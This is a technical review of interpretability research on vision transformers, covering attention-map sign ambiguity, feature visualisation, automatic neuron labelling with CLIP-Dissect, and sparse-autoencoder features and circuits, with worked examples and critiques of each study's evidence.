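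For standard classifiers, they decoded the tokens from the second-to-last block. CLIP has no class head, so they instead measured each patch token's similarity to the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

| Model | Training | Object scores higher | Accuracy on these images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 98.7% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k, with SAM | 6.4% | 92.4% |
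| DeiT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet-1k | 1.4% | 90.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | no labels, then a class head | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| CLIP-B/16 | captions | 2.0% | not given |

Most of the ViT classifiers were aligned, including all the standard versions of ViT-B/16. The exceptions closely resemble aligned models. The models in the first two rows have the same architecture and dataset, but the second was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights that still work well when changed slightly. DeiT-B and DeiT-S are two sizes of the same design. All the CLIP-style models were inverted.

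High-norm background tokens do not explain the inversion, because Schaffer and colleagues still found it when they compared only the directions of the vectors. Registers did not determine the result either, since models with and without them could be aligned.

Inverted maps still contain information. For DeiT-S, reversing the map would give the object the higher score in about 98.6% of images. But finding out that a model's maps are inverted requires some images with outlined objects. A model near 50%, labeled "unexplainable", might have maps unrelated to the objects, or maps that are aligned for some classes and inverted for others. In the second-to-last block of DINOv2-L/14, for example, the maps were inverted for animals but not for other things.

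### Why training does not settle the sign

The class head uses the sum of what attention adds to the class token, and different patch contents can produce the same sum. Schaffer and colleagues proved that a one-block toy transformer can classify optimally with attention maps that are aligned, inverted or nearly flat. In a simplified version, there are three patches with the dog in the first, and their evidence for "dog" is 6, 1 and 1. Attention adds up the stored values, multiplies the sum by a fixed weight, and adds the result to every token, including the class token, which starts at zero.

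| Stored in the patches | Attention weight | Class token | Patches after attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1 | 1 | 8 | 14, 9, 9 |
| −6, −1, −1 | −1 | 8 | 2, 7, 7 |
| 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 | 100 | 8 | 8.06, 8.01, 8.01 |

The class token is 8 in every version, so the loss is the same and training does not favor any version. But the dog's patch has the highest score in the first version, the lowest in the second, and nearly the same score as the other patches in the third.

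The proof does not show which version a real ViT will learn. To study this, Schaffer and colleagues trained small ViTs on artificial images with an object placed in random noise. Classifiers tended to be aligned when the object varied less than the background and inverted when it varied more. When the two varied by similar amounts, the maps were mostly unexplainable. The same data and settings could still give different results from different random starting weights.

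The same ambiguity affects feed-forward weights. In the second version of the toy example, a neuron that detects dogs would write a negative value into the patch token, and attention would later turn that value into evidence for a dog. Decoding the neuron's output weights directly would suggest that it lowers the "dog" score. One has to change the neuron's activation and measure the effect on the class token to see whether it raises or lowers the score.

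## Feed-forward neurons in ViTs

Ghiasi and colleagues adapted activation maximisation to find out what the feed-forward neurons of ViT-B/16 respond to. This method searches for an image that excites a unit as much as possible. It had worked for convolutional networks but had produced poor images for ViTs.

### Making an image for one neuron

A neuron has a separate activation at each of the 196 patches. Ghiasi and colleagues add these up and maximise the total. If Aₚ(x) is the neuron's activation at patch p for image x, then

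L(x) = Σₚ Aₚ(x)

x* = argmax over x of Σₖ [L(aₖ(x)) − λ · TV(aₖ(x))]

TV is total variation, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ a lot, and λ is a small weight (0.00005). Their printed formula has a plus sign before λ, but they describe the term as a penalty. Each aₖ is a random alteration of the image. The search takes 400 steps from random noise, and at every step it tries to excite the neuron with eight altered copies of the current image. Three alterations go into each copy:

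- Jitter shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
- Colour shift multiplies the pixel values by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.7, then adds a random amount to each colour channel.
- Noise adds a different random amount to every pixel. It starts strong and fades to nothing by the last step. (Ghiasi and colleagues call this "Gaussian smoothing", although it doesn't blur anything.)

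A pattern that excites the neuron only at one exact position or with exact pixel values will fail on most of the copies, so the search favours patterns that still excite the neuron after small changes. Jitter may be especially useful in a ViT, because the patches lie on a fixed grid and the response to an edge depends on where it falls within a patch. Without the shifts, the search could produce a pattern that works only at one alignment with the grid.

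Ghiasi and colleagues displayed each optimised image beside the ImageNet photographs that activated the neuron most, along with a map of its activations. For one neuron in block 5, the optimised image looked like gravel. The photograph that activated it most showed a lizard on a gravel road, and its activations were high on the gravel and low on the lizard. Without the map, the photograph could not have ruled out that the neuron was responding to the lizard. They made optimised images for 38 models, including several later ViT variants.

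### Why the keys, queries and values were unreadable

The same search failed on the keys, queries and values of the attention layers. It produced images full of fine, repetitive patterns that looked much alike for early and late blocks. Ghiasi and colleagues hypothesize that these results differ from those for the feed-forward layer because of superposition. Keys, queries and values have 768 coordinates each, so the network would have to pack many concepts into every coordinate, while the feed-forward layer has 3,072 and could keep concepts more separate.

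GELU also acts on each feed-forward neuron separately, so it can be useful for the network to align features with individual neurons. No such function acts on the keys, queries and values. Within a head, the queries and keys affect the result only through their dot products, which don't change when both vectors rotate together. For example, rotating the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) by 90 degrees gives (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the dot product is 5 in both cases. Rotating the values need not change the output either, because the linear map after the heads can undo the rotation. A single coordinate of a key therefore need not mean anything, however many coordinates there are.

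Width alone also cannot explain why the 3,072 neurons are readable. A wider space has room for more separate directions, but width doesn't cause those directions to align with individual neurons. Network Dissection found object detectors in 49 of the 256 channels in AlexNet's conv5, which suggests that a narrow layer can have readable units if a nonlinearity acts on them. However, AlexNet may have fewer concepts to represent than a ViT, so this comparison doesn't rule out an effect of width.

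Some of Ghiasi and colleagues' examples do support the crowding explanation. The images for the inputs of the attention layers, which also have 768 coordinates, were roughly meaningful in early blocks and became unreadable in later ones. Neither width nor a nonlinearity can explain the change, because the width is the same in every block and none of these inputs has passed directly through a nonlinearity. A growing number of concepts could explain it, but early tokens are also closer to the patch embedding, whose filters are simple patterns, and that might make them easier to visualise.

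Training ViTs that keep GELU but have only 768 feed-forward neurons per block could help separate the two explanations. If their images were still readable, width would not be the main cause. Another test would be to rotate the 3,072 outputs, as Bau and colleagues did with conv5. If the rotated units gave equally clear images, the clarity would not depend on the original axes.

These findings all depend on people judging how readable the images are. An unreadable image may also result from a failure of the search, since fine patterns are a known problem in AlexNet too.

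### From textures to objects, and to backgrounds

ViT-B/32 shows much the same progression with depth as AlexNet. Its early neurons respond to edges and textures, later ones to parts of objects, and the deepest to whole objects. AlexNet's design encourages this order because its early channels receive input from only a small part of the image. A ViT's first block can already combine information from the whole image, so training must have produced the order there.

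Some neurons respond to the setting instead of the object. One in block 6 of ViT-B/16 responded to grass together with snow. The photograph that activated it most strongly showed a wolf, but the neuron was active only on the patches around the animal.

Ghiasi and colleagues also tested whether the network relies on backgrounds, since neurons can respond to backgrounds without the network relying on them. They covered parts of training images, using ImageNet's bounding boxes (rectangles around the labelled objects), and measured top-5 accuracy.

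| Network | Full image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 95.6% | 31.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.4% | 93.9% | 28.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 19.7% |

The ViTs performed better when shown only the background, and their performance also dropped less when the background was removed. The "object only" images still contain some background, since a rectangle around a wolf includes some of the snow at its feet. The networks may also have been trained on different data, in which case the architecture would not explain the whole gap.

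### Neurons for "from above" and "music"

A ViT trained with captions has another kind of neuron, according to Ghiasi and colleagues. They applied their method to CLIP models and described several neurons that they did not see in ViTs trained only as classifiers:

| Block of the CLIP model | What the strongest images have in common |
|---|---|
| 5 | separate pictures side by side, such as "before and after" views of an airport |
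| not given | scenes from a high viewpoint |
| not given | many copies of the same thing, whether people or objects |
| 10 | morbidity: skeletons, zombies, bloody weapons |
| 10 | music: loudspeakers, a record player, a performer |

Neurons in the classifiers, by contrast, responded to single kinds of object or to common backgrounds. Captions contain prepositions, adjectives and general themes, so detecting these can help a network match images to captions. It is less useful for sorting images into 1,000 object categories.

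The morbidity and music neurons are the best evidence that neurons respond to abstract concepts, because a skeleton and a bloody weapon look nothing alike. The images for the "before and after" neuron all contain a sharp boundary between two pictures, so it may respond to that boundary and have no connection with the words. Ghiasi and colleagues displayed only seven of the ten strongest images for morbidity and for music, and did not count how many neurons of each kind the two types of model have. The examples therefore show that CLIP models can have such neurons, but not how common they are.

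### MACO: fixed strengths, free positions

For ViTs and other large networks, optimised images tend to contain far more fine detail than photographs. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) proposed MACO, a method that prevents the optimisation from adding this excess detail.

Any image is a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its bright and dark stripes fall. Fine detail comes from strong waves with narrow stripes. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

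x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ adds up the waves to make the image. The search can shift a wave with narrow stripes so that it lines up with other waves to form an edge, but it cannot make the wave stronger. MACO searches over phase because people in experiments recognised objects mainly by phase. Because the magnitudes come from simple averages, MACO also avoids the main risk of an image generator, which can add details it learned from photographs.

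Fel and colleagues compared MACO with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, which also builds images from waves but lets their magnitudes change. For 500 output units of a ViT, they measured how far the generated images were from natural ones and whether six other classifiers recognised the intended category.

| Measure | MACO | Olah's method |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from photographs of the class (lower is better) | 1,097 | 1,817 |
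| FID, the distance between the two sets of images (lower is better) | 242 | 258 |
| Accuracy of the other classifiers | 48–84% | 25–62% |

MACO has an advantage in the first two rows because it takes its magnitudes from natural images. Recognition by other classifiers is a better test, although it also favors images that look typical of a category. Fel and colleagues point out that if a network relied on an unusual feature, an accurate image of that feature might score badly. Images that looked more natural also activated the units less. In FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts patches of different sizes, the average output was 5.1 with MACO's random crops and noise, and 11.7 without them.

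In a study with 174 people, each participant saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to choose the copy that would excite an output unit more. Some participants also saw images optimised for the unit with either MACO or Olah's method, and a control group saw none. MACO's images helped significantly, but Olah's did not help significantly more than no images.

People did worse on the ViT than on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The estimated gap means that someone who was right 80% of the time for ResNet-50 would be right about 71% of the time for the ViT. The statistical model that Fel and colleagues chose applies the same gap to people who saw no optimised images, so the ViT's photographs may have been harder to guess, rather than its optimised images harder to read.

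The study covered only output units, so it provides little evidence about feed-forward neurons. Fel and colleagues showed MACO images for channels inside a ViT and a FlexiViT, but did not test whether the images help people predict what the channels do.

### Tracing a residual coordinate back to the image

*Vision Transformer Visualization* (Nguyen, Dinh and colleagues, 2022) draws a picture of a unit without any search. The method starts from the patch embedding, where each residual coordinate has a filter of 16 × 16 × 3 weights. It multiplies the filter by the patch, pixel by pixel, and displays the products. For later blocks, it combines the pictures from the previous block, weighting each patch by the attention it receives, averaged over the heads.

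Filter 714 gave clear pictures of elephants and fish, and filter 732 gave clear pictures of dogs and cats. From this, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that a ViT's large first filters can respond to several types of object. The pictures are weak evidence for that because they show the products of weights and pixel values without summing them. A coordinate's value, before the network adds the position embedding, is the sum of those products. For example, if a filter has the weights −1 and +1 and both pixels are 1, the products −1 and +1 could both be visible in the picture, but the coordinate's value is 0.

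The pictures for later blocks leave out more because they ignore the feed-forward layers and build coordinate 10 of one block only from coordinate 10 of the block before. In a real ViT, the value and output maps of attention mix all 768 coordinates. The later pictures therefore mostly show which patches attention connects.

The same work has better evidence about whole tokens. Nguyen and colleagues clustered the patch tokens of photographs that contained at least two objects. In deeper layers, the clusters matched the objects more closely, so a dog's patches grouped together and apart from a cat's. When they cut the images into an 8 × 8 grid and shuffled the pieces, this grouping largely disappeared. But two dog tokens can be similar across all 768 coordinates together even if no single coordinate responds to dogs.

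### How CLIP-Dissect finds a word for a unit

A person still has to name what each neuron's pictures show, and a ViT-B/16 has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Network Dissection automates the naming, but only for concepts that people have outlined in photographs. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces the outlines with a CLIP model, which can measure how well any word fits any image. The method needs a collection of images and a list of words. Oikarinen and Weng normally used the 20,000 most common English words.

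1. CLIP turns every image and every word into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors measures how well the word fits the image.
2. The network under study processes the same images. For each unit, the method records one number per image, such as the average of its activation map.
3. The method compares the unit's strongest images with each word and chooses the word with the highest score.

The score has to do more than find a word that fits the images, or general words would win too often. Take a layer with two units. The two strongest images for unit A show zebras, and those for unit B show horses. Suppose CLIP gives each zebra image a probability of 0.4 for "zebra" and 0.5 for "animal", and each horse image 0.05 for "zebra" and 0.5 for "animal". Multiplying the probabilities over a unit's two images gives the fit:

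| Word | Fit to unit A | Fit to unit B | Average | Score for A: log(fit / average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 0.16 | 0.0025 | 0.081 | 0.68 |
| animal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

"Animal" fits unit A's images better than "zebra" does, but it fits unit B's images equally well. Dividing each label's score by its average over the layer removes the advantage of "animal", so unit A gets the label "zebra". This is a form of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than expected by chance.

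The full method uses each unit's 100 strongest images, and the "soft" in its name, SoftWPMI, refers to how it treats them. It gives each image a probability w of belonging to the unit's concept, from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth. An image then multiplies the fit by

1 + w · (p − 1)

where p is the probability of the word for that image. If p is 0, the strongest image multiplies the fit by 0.002 and the hundredth by 0.03. A single image that doesn't match therefore cannot reduce the whole product to zero, and a mismatch matters less further down the list. Real scores are much smaller than in the example, where only a few words share the probability.

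Oikarinen and Weng suggest treating a unit as interpretable if its score is above 0.16. They derived this value from people's ratings of labels for ResNet units, so it may not suit a ViT.

CLIP-Dissect relies on how CLIP represents a whole image and doesn't use where in the image a unit activates. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, it labelled a unit that probably detects stripes as "zebra" and one that probably detects blue as "underwater". It missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds. These mistakes are most likely for simple visual properties, which is a problem when using the method to compare early layers with late ones.

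Oikarinen and Weng also tried the method on a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. Near the end of the network, many of the highest-scoring units had labels for places, such as kitchens and highways, even though ImageNet's categories are mostly objects. The paper shows only the highest-scoring units, so place labels may be less common in the layer as a whole.

### Colours first, objects last

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label units in every block of four ViTs. All four have 12 blocks and 768 residual coordinates but were trained differently. For comparison, the paper also labelled units in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. It used about 113,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and Broden, and the same list of 20,000 words.

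| Model | What it learned from | Average cut-off | Units above it, average per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | labels of ImageNet-21k | 0.17 | 317 of 768 |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 0.21 | 323 of 768 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 0.17 | 309 of 768 |
| MAE | filling in hidden parts of images | 0.17 | 331 of 768 |

A unit passed if it scored above the mean for its block, and about 40% did. This share depends on how unevenly the scores in a block are spread, not on how high they are, so it doesn't show that 40% of a ViT's units are interpretable. If every score in a block doubled, the mean would double too and the same units would pass. Dorszewski and colleagues chose this cut-off to get a similar number of labels from every block and model, and they acknowledge that it hides differences in interpretability. With a fixed cut-off, DINOv2 would have had more labelled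 units than the other models.

The cut-off is better for comparing what the labels are about. In all four ViTs, colours were the largest category in the first block and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle blocks, and objects, animals and plants became dominant towards the end. ResNet-50 had the same general order, but its middle layers had more textures than the ViTs' middle blocks.

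Early blocks also had fewer than 100 distinct labels, and late blocks had roughly twice as many. In the first block of the supervised ViT, 19 units had the label "green", whereas in late blocks a word usually appeared only once or twice. Part of this increase may come from the available vocabulary. Only 45 of the words left after the cut-off were colours, compared with 449 for objects and machines, so there are fewer possible labels for a block full of colour units. Two units that respond to different shades of green would probably get the same label.

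Dorszewski and colleagues took the five images that most strongly activated each unit and gave them to a network trained to predict how complex people find a picture. The average predicted complexity rose with depth in every model except DINOv2, where it dipped after the middle blocks before rising again. This separate measurement doesn't depend on CLIP's labels or on how anyone sorted them into categories, so the trend from simple to complex images is probably real.

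The mix of labels depended on how the network was trained. In CLIP's late blocks, about a quarter of the labelled units had labels for activities, such as golf or cooking, which often appear in captions. In MAE's middle blocks, almost half had labels for textures and materials, which makes sense for a network trained to fill in missing pixels. Further training on a narrow task, such as telling 200 bird species apart, generally reduced the number of different labels in late blocks.

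### "Green" is not a feed-forward neuron

Dorszewski and colleagues call their units neurons, as Ghiasi and colleagues do, but the two groups studied different parts of the feed-forward layer. Ghiasi and colleagues used the 3,072 values that GELU outputs. Dorszewski and colleagues used the 768 values after the next linear map, which are residual coordinates. Each of these is a weighted sum of all the neurons:

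yⱼ = bⱼ + Σₙ Wⱼₙ hₙ

Here hₙ is the activation of neuron n, Wⱼₙ is its weight for coordinate j, and bⱼ is a constant. Suppose one neuron responds to green things and another to dogs, and each has a weight of 0.5 for coordinate 10. Both neurons are easy to interpret, but the coordinate is harder to interpret because it responds to both green things and dogs. A coordinate can also be easier to interpret than the neurons it adds up, for example if each neuron responds to a different shade of green.

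The count of 19 "green" units does not show that the network learned 19 separate green detectors. A single green neuron with large weights for 19 coordinates would raise all of them whenever it is active, and CLIP-Dissect could then give all 19 the same label. CLIP-Dissect also ignores whatever makes a coordinate strongly negative.

Ghiasi and colleagues got no clear images from keys, queries and values, while Dorszewski and colleagues found labels for feed-forward outputs in every block. These results need not conflict over whether 768-coordinate layers are readable, because the studies examined different parts of the network and used different tests. An optimised image may show nothing recognisable, but CLIP-Dissect always returns a best word for each unit, and some of those words always score above the layer mean. A label above the mean is therefore weaker evidence of a readable unit than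 a clear image that matches the unit's strongest photographs.

The studies agree on the order in which simple and complex concepts appear across blocks, but this finding doesn't apply to individual units. The label of residual coordinate 10 gives no information about feed-forward neuron 10, and one can't infer the share of readable neurons from the share of labelled coordinates. Comparing the two kinds of unit would require running the same labelling method on both in the same ViT, with the same images, words and fixed cut-off.

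## Sparse autoencoder features and circuits in ViTs

A residual coordinate of a ViT can mix unrelated concepts, such as green things and dogs. One way around this is to look for other directions in the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns a large set of such directions and rewrites each token's vector as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is an SAE feature, and the feature's activation is its coefficient in the sum.

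### How a TopK SAE works

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used a common variety, the TopK SAE. For a token's vector x, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

W_enc gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, which gives z. W_dec contains a direction for each feature, and multiplying it by z sums the directions of the kept features, weighted by their scores. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and the offset b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x.

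In the earlier example of superposition, two coordinates store "green", "striped" and "dog" as directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose an SAE has learned exactly these three directions, with b = 0 and k = 1. The last column of the table gives the squared length of the error x − x̂ as a share of the squared length of x.

| In the image | x | Scores for green, striped, dog | After TopK | x̂ | Unexplained |
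|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | (0.87, 0.5) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (0.87, 0.5) | 0% |
| striped | (−0.87, 0.5) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | (−0.87, 0.5) | 0% |
| dog | (0, −1) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | (0, −1) | 0% |
| strong green, weaker stripes | (0.87, 1.5) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.30, 0.75) | 25% |

The second coordinate is 0.5 for both green and striped things, so it doesn't distinguish them, but each has its own feature. In the last row, green is present at strength 2 and stripes at strength 1. The SAE detects green at the wrong strength and misses the stripes.

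If most images contain only one of the three concepts, any set of three directions other than the concepts' own would leave an error on many images, so training favours the concepts' own directions. This argument assumes that concepts are rare and that each has a single direction. An SAE returns features for every token even if these assumptions are false, so researchers still have to check whether the features are meaningful.

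The researchers trained a separate SAE for each layer of three models, on residual-stream activations from ImageNet-1k images. The models were a ViT-B/16 trained on labels, a CLIP ViT-B/16, and a DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers. They don't state which dataset the supervised ViT was trained on, but its ImageNet accuracy of 84.9% is well above that of PyTorch's ImageNet-1k version, so it was probably trained on a larger one.

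They kept only SAEs that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Deeper layers, except for the last two, generally needed more features or a larger k to meet this threshold. One feature in layer 8 of the supervised ViT is numbered 3,063, so that layer's SAE has about four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

### Features against raw neurons

To test whether people can interpret the features, the researchers mixed them with raw neurons and rated both without knowing which was which. They sampled 640 units per layer and scored each one 1 if it was interpretable, 0.5 if it might be, and 0 if it was not. Sixteen students with no background in this kind of research did the same for about two hours each. Both groups rated the features significantly higher than the neurons in every layer.

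The paper's "raw neurons" are almost certainly coordinates of the residual stream. The paper doesn't define the term, but the SAEs take the residual stream as input, and the paper describes them as decomposing neurons into features. There was little reason to expect these coordinates to be readable, so they are a weak baseline for the SAE features. The ratings don't show that SAE features are easier to read than the 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each block, for which Ghiasi and colleagues got recognisable images.

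Raters saw the patches that activated a unit most, as well as the whole images. The patches help in early layers, where a feature often responds to a single patch and the rest of the image is a distraction. Some early features that seemed uninterpretable turned out to be simple once people looked at the patch. But these ratings, like Network Dissection labels, give little information about moderate activations.

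Raters gave features in the middle layers lower scores than those in the early and late layers. The researchers found that many middle features represent things that take effort to recognise, such as the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. That may be right, but a "no" from a rater could equally mean that the feature has no consistent meaning.

They then labelled 200 features in each layer by hand, 6,600 in total. That is 11 layers per model, numbered 0 to 10, but these ViTs have 12 blocks, so "all layers" seems to leave one out, probably the output of the last block.

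Each label belongs to one of eleven categories, such as line, colour, texture, object and background. In all three models, lines and colours were common in early layers and objects in late ones. Dorszewski and colleagues found much the same order when they labelled residual coordinates automatically. Two of the categories are "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable", so the SAEs did not fully separate the concepts.

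Hand labelling is subjective, as the researchers acknowledge. They wrote definitions for the categories and repeatedly checked one another's labels. The sixteen students had no stake in the result, which partly answers the objection, but they judged whether a feature was interpretable, not whether its label was right. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, used more raters, with five Mechanical Turk workers for each of about 1,000 features, and report that the workers found the features highly consistent. Their SAE used CLIP patch tokens that they had first smoothed to make similar patches more alike, which may have made the features more consistent, so the result does not transfer directly to an ImageNet classifier.

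### Corners, curves and positions

Feature 5 in layer 0 of the supervised ViT responds to L-shaped corners that lie well within a patch, but not to those that fall across several patches. This is what one would expect from filters on a fixed grid. By layer 5, the features are much less tied to the grid. Feature 156 in that layer responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

Curve detectors are well known from convolutional networks, so the researchers tested for them directly. They drew artificial images with a curve inside each patch, varying the angle and amount of bend, and recorded each candidate feature's highest activation at each angle. The second-layer features they tested each preferred a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. Because every curve fitted inside a patch, the test doesn't show whether these features share the corner detector's trouble with shapes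 that cross a patch boundary. The highest activation also shows only that a feature can respond to a curve at a given angle, not how reliably it does.

Other features respond to a place in the image, whatever is there. To find them, the researchers measured how much a patch's position reveals about whether the feature is active:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ / f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ) / (1 − f))]

T is the number of patches, fₚ is how often the feature is active at patch p, and f is how often it is active overall. A feature that is active equally often at every patch scores 0. One that is always active in the top row of a 14 × 14 grid and never elsewhere has f = 1/14 and scores 0.26 with natural logarithms. The researchers counted a feature as a position detector if it scored above 0.05.

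In early layers these detectors marked particular rows, columns or patches, and in deeper layers they covered vaguer areas. Together they covered the whole image. The cut-off probably excludes some of the most precise detectors from the count, because a feature that is always active at one patch out of 196 and never elsewhere scores only 0.03.

The images that most strongly activate a position detector have only the location of the activation in common, so a method that looks for a shared object in them would fail. Tools such as CLIP-Dissect do not use this location.

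### From features to circuits

A circuit is a small set of linked units that accounts for a prediction. It can show how the network gets from green patches to the answer "Granny Smith", which labels do not explain. The residual replacement model builds circuits out of SAE features, linking each feature to features in the next layer.

The researchers first average each feature's activation over all tokens, which discards where in the image it occurred. They then estimate the importance of a link from feature u to feature d:

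importance = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

Here m is the score of the class minus the mean score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u. If m rises by 0.5 for each unit of d, d rises by 0.4 for each unit of u, and u is 3 above its median, the importance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. The search starts in the last layer and keeps the k features that matter most to the class. In the layer before, it keeps the k features most strongly linked to those, and it repeats this step back to the first layer.

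For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the supervised ViT's circuit has features for green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes in layer 6 and round fruit in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape, and it persists through the last layer. Similarly, in the circuit for an upward-bulging curve, colour-contrast features feed a line detector, and line features feed curve features.

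These examples were selected, and it is easy to read a neat explanation into a diagram, so switching features off is a stronger test. The circuit for "freight car" included a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. For each of seven classes, the researchers used the circuit of one photograph to find a misleading feature of this kind, then switched it off.

Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, and the network got better at telling real members of a class from images that contained only the misleading cue. Its score on that task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904. A method that analyses all the training images of each class scored 0.917. So the graffiti label was good enough to predict the effect of removing the feature, at least for classes already known to have this problem.

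### What a faithfulness of 94.1% means

To evaluate circuits more widely, the researchers replaced everything outside a circuit with its median activation and measured how much of the class score survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

If the full network scores 10, an empty circuit scores 2 and the circuit being tested scores 8, the tested circuit's faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75%. The table shows averages over 1,500 ImageNet images. "Corrected" means the researchers adjusted the gradients used to find the links, because gradients in ViTs are noisy.

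| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| selected neurons | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| selected neurons, corrected | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| selected features | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| selected features, corrected | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The 94.1% figure summarises circuits of many sizes, from none of the features to all of them, so it does not mean that the three features per layer in a typical diagram preserve 94.1% of the score. Fairly small circuits must already do well, though, since random circuits of the same sizes average 30.2%.

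The gap between features and neurons is large, but it does not measure readability. A feature's direction runs through all 768 coordinates, so keeping three features can restore a pattern across the whole vector, while keeping three neurons restores only three numbers. Directions that compress the activations well could therefore outscore single neurons even if nobody could say what they represent. The scores also depend heavily on the correction, which raised the neurons' score from 26.3% to 61.4% without changing the neurons.

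A circuit can also include error nodes, which carry whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. A circuit that relies on these nodes would be faithful to the model without explaining its behavior, and the figures don't separate out their contribution.

The researchers also removed each circuit from the network to test whether the prediction depended on it. This caused 99.6% damage for the supervised ViT's features, but removing random features caused 78.1%, so the test is weak. In a more useful test, they switched off a circuit's features in one layer and measured the effect on its features in later layers. Those activations fell by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% in random circuits. The links are therefore partly causal, but they leave much of what drives each feature unexplained.

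### Circuits made of connections

The residual replacement model skips over attention and feed-forward layers, so it doesn't show which of them moved the information. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), the nodes are whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, and a circuit is a set of connections between them. Based on the connection types listed in the paper, a ViT-B has about 2,000 connections.

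They paired each photograph with a copy in which software had replaced the object with plausible background, and ran the network on both. Connections inside the circuit carried their activations from the original photograph, while those outside it carried theirs from the copy. They went through the connections one at a time and dropped any whose removal barely changed the score of the correct class.

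In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly all of the accuracy on their class. The best earlier method needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy. The small circuits account only for the difference the object makes between two images with the same background. The other connections still carry that background, and Ghiasi and colleagues found that ViTs can classify some images from the background alone.

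Repeating the search on other photographs of the same class gave a different circuit each time. The overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 would score 80/120, or 0.67. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy in the network, where several routes can do the same job. If so, a faithful circuit is one of several sufficient routes, and this may also be true of circuits made of features.

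Circuits can also be used to change a model's behaviour. CLIP models tend to misclassify an image when someone writes the name of another object on it. In the same study, suppressing the circuits for this effect in an OpenCLIP model cut the success rate of such attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Each node in these circuits is an entire head or layer, so the results don't show what any single unit responds to.

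### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE that leaves up to 15% of the residual stream unexplained may be missing something the network needs. In the Granny Smith circuit, the error nodes seem to play a significant part in two of the steps between layers. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing the output of the last feed-forward layer of a DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with a TopK SAE's reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 82.2%.

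The residual replacement model keeps the error as a node, which preserves the computation but does not explain it. DUNE avoids the error by splitting each unit into subunits that sum exactly to the original. The units in this experiment are the residual coordinates that the feed-forward layer outputs.

Suppose a coordinate equals 2 × fur + 3 × strings + 1 × brightness, where each word stands for the activation of one neuron. It responds to dogs through the fur neuron and to violins through the strings neuron. DUNE collects the tokens that activate the coordinate most and records how much each neuron contributed. The dog tokens and the violin tokens form separate clusters, so it makes two subunits:

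- dog = 2 × fur + 0.5 × brightness
- violin = 3 × strings + 0.5 × brightness

Brightness contributes equally to both clusters, so each gets half its weight. For a bright photograph of a dog, with fur and brightness at 1 and strings at 0, the subunits have values 2.5 and 0.5, which sum to the original 3. The clustering algorithm determines how many subunits a coordinate gets, and a coordinate with a single cluster is not split.

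Bağcı and colleagues compared the results with several kinds of SAE. Coherence measures how similar the network's own representations are for the 100 images that activate a unit most.

| Units in DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Coherence | Accuracy with rebuilt activations | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| original coordinates | 36.2% | 84.3% | not applicable |
| TopK SAE | 47.6% | 82.2% | 81.2% |
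| Archetypal SAE | 51.6% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9% | 84.3% | 91.7% |

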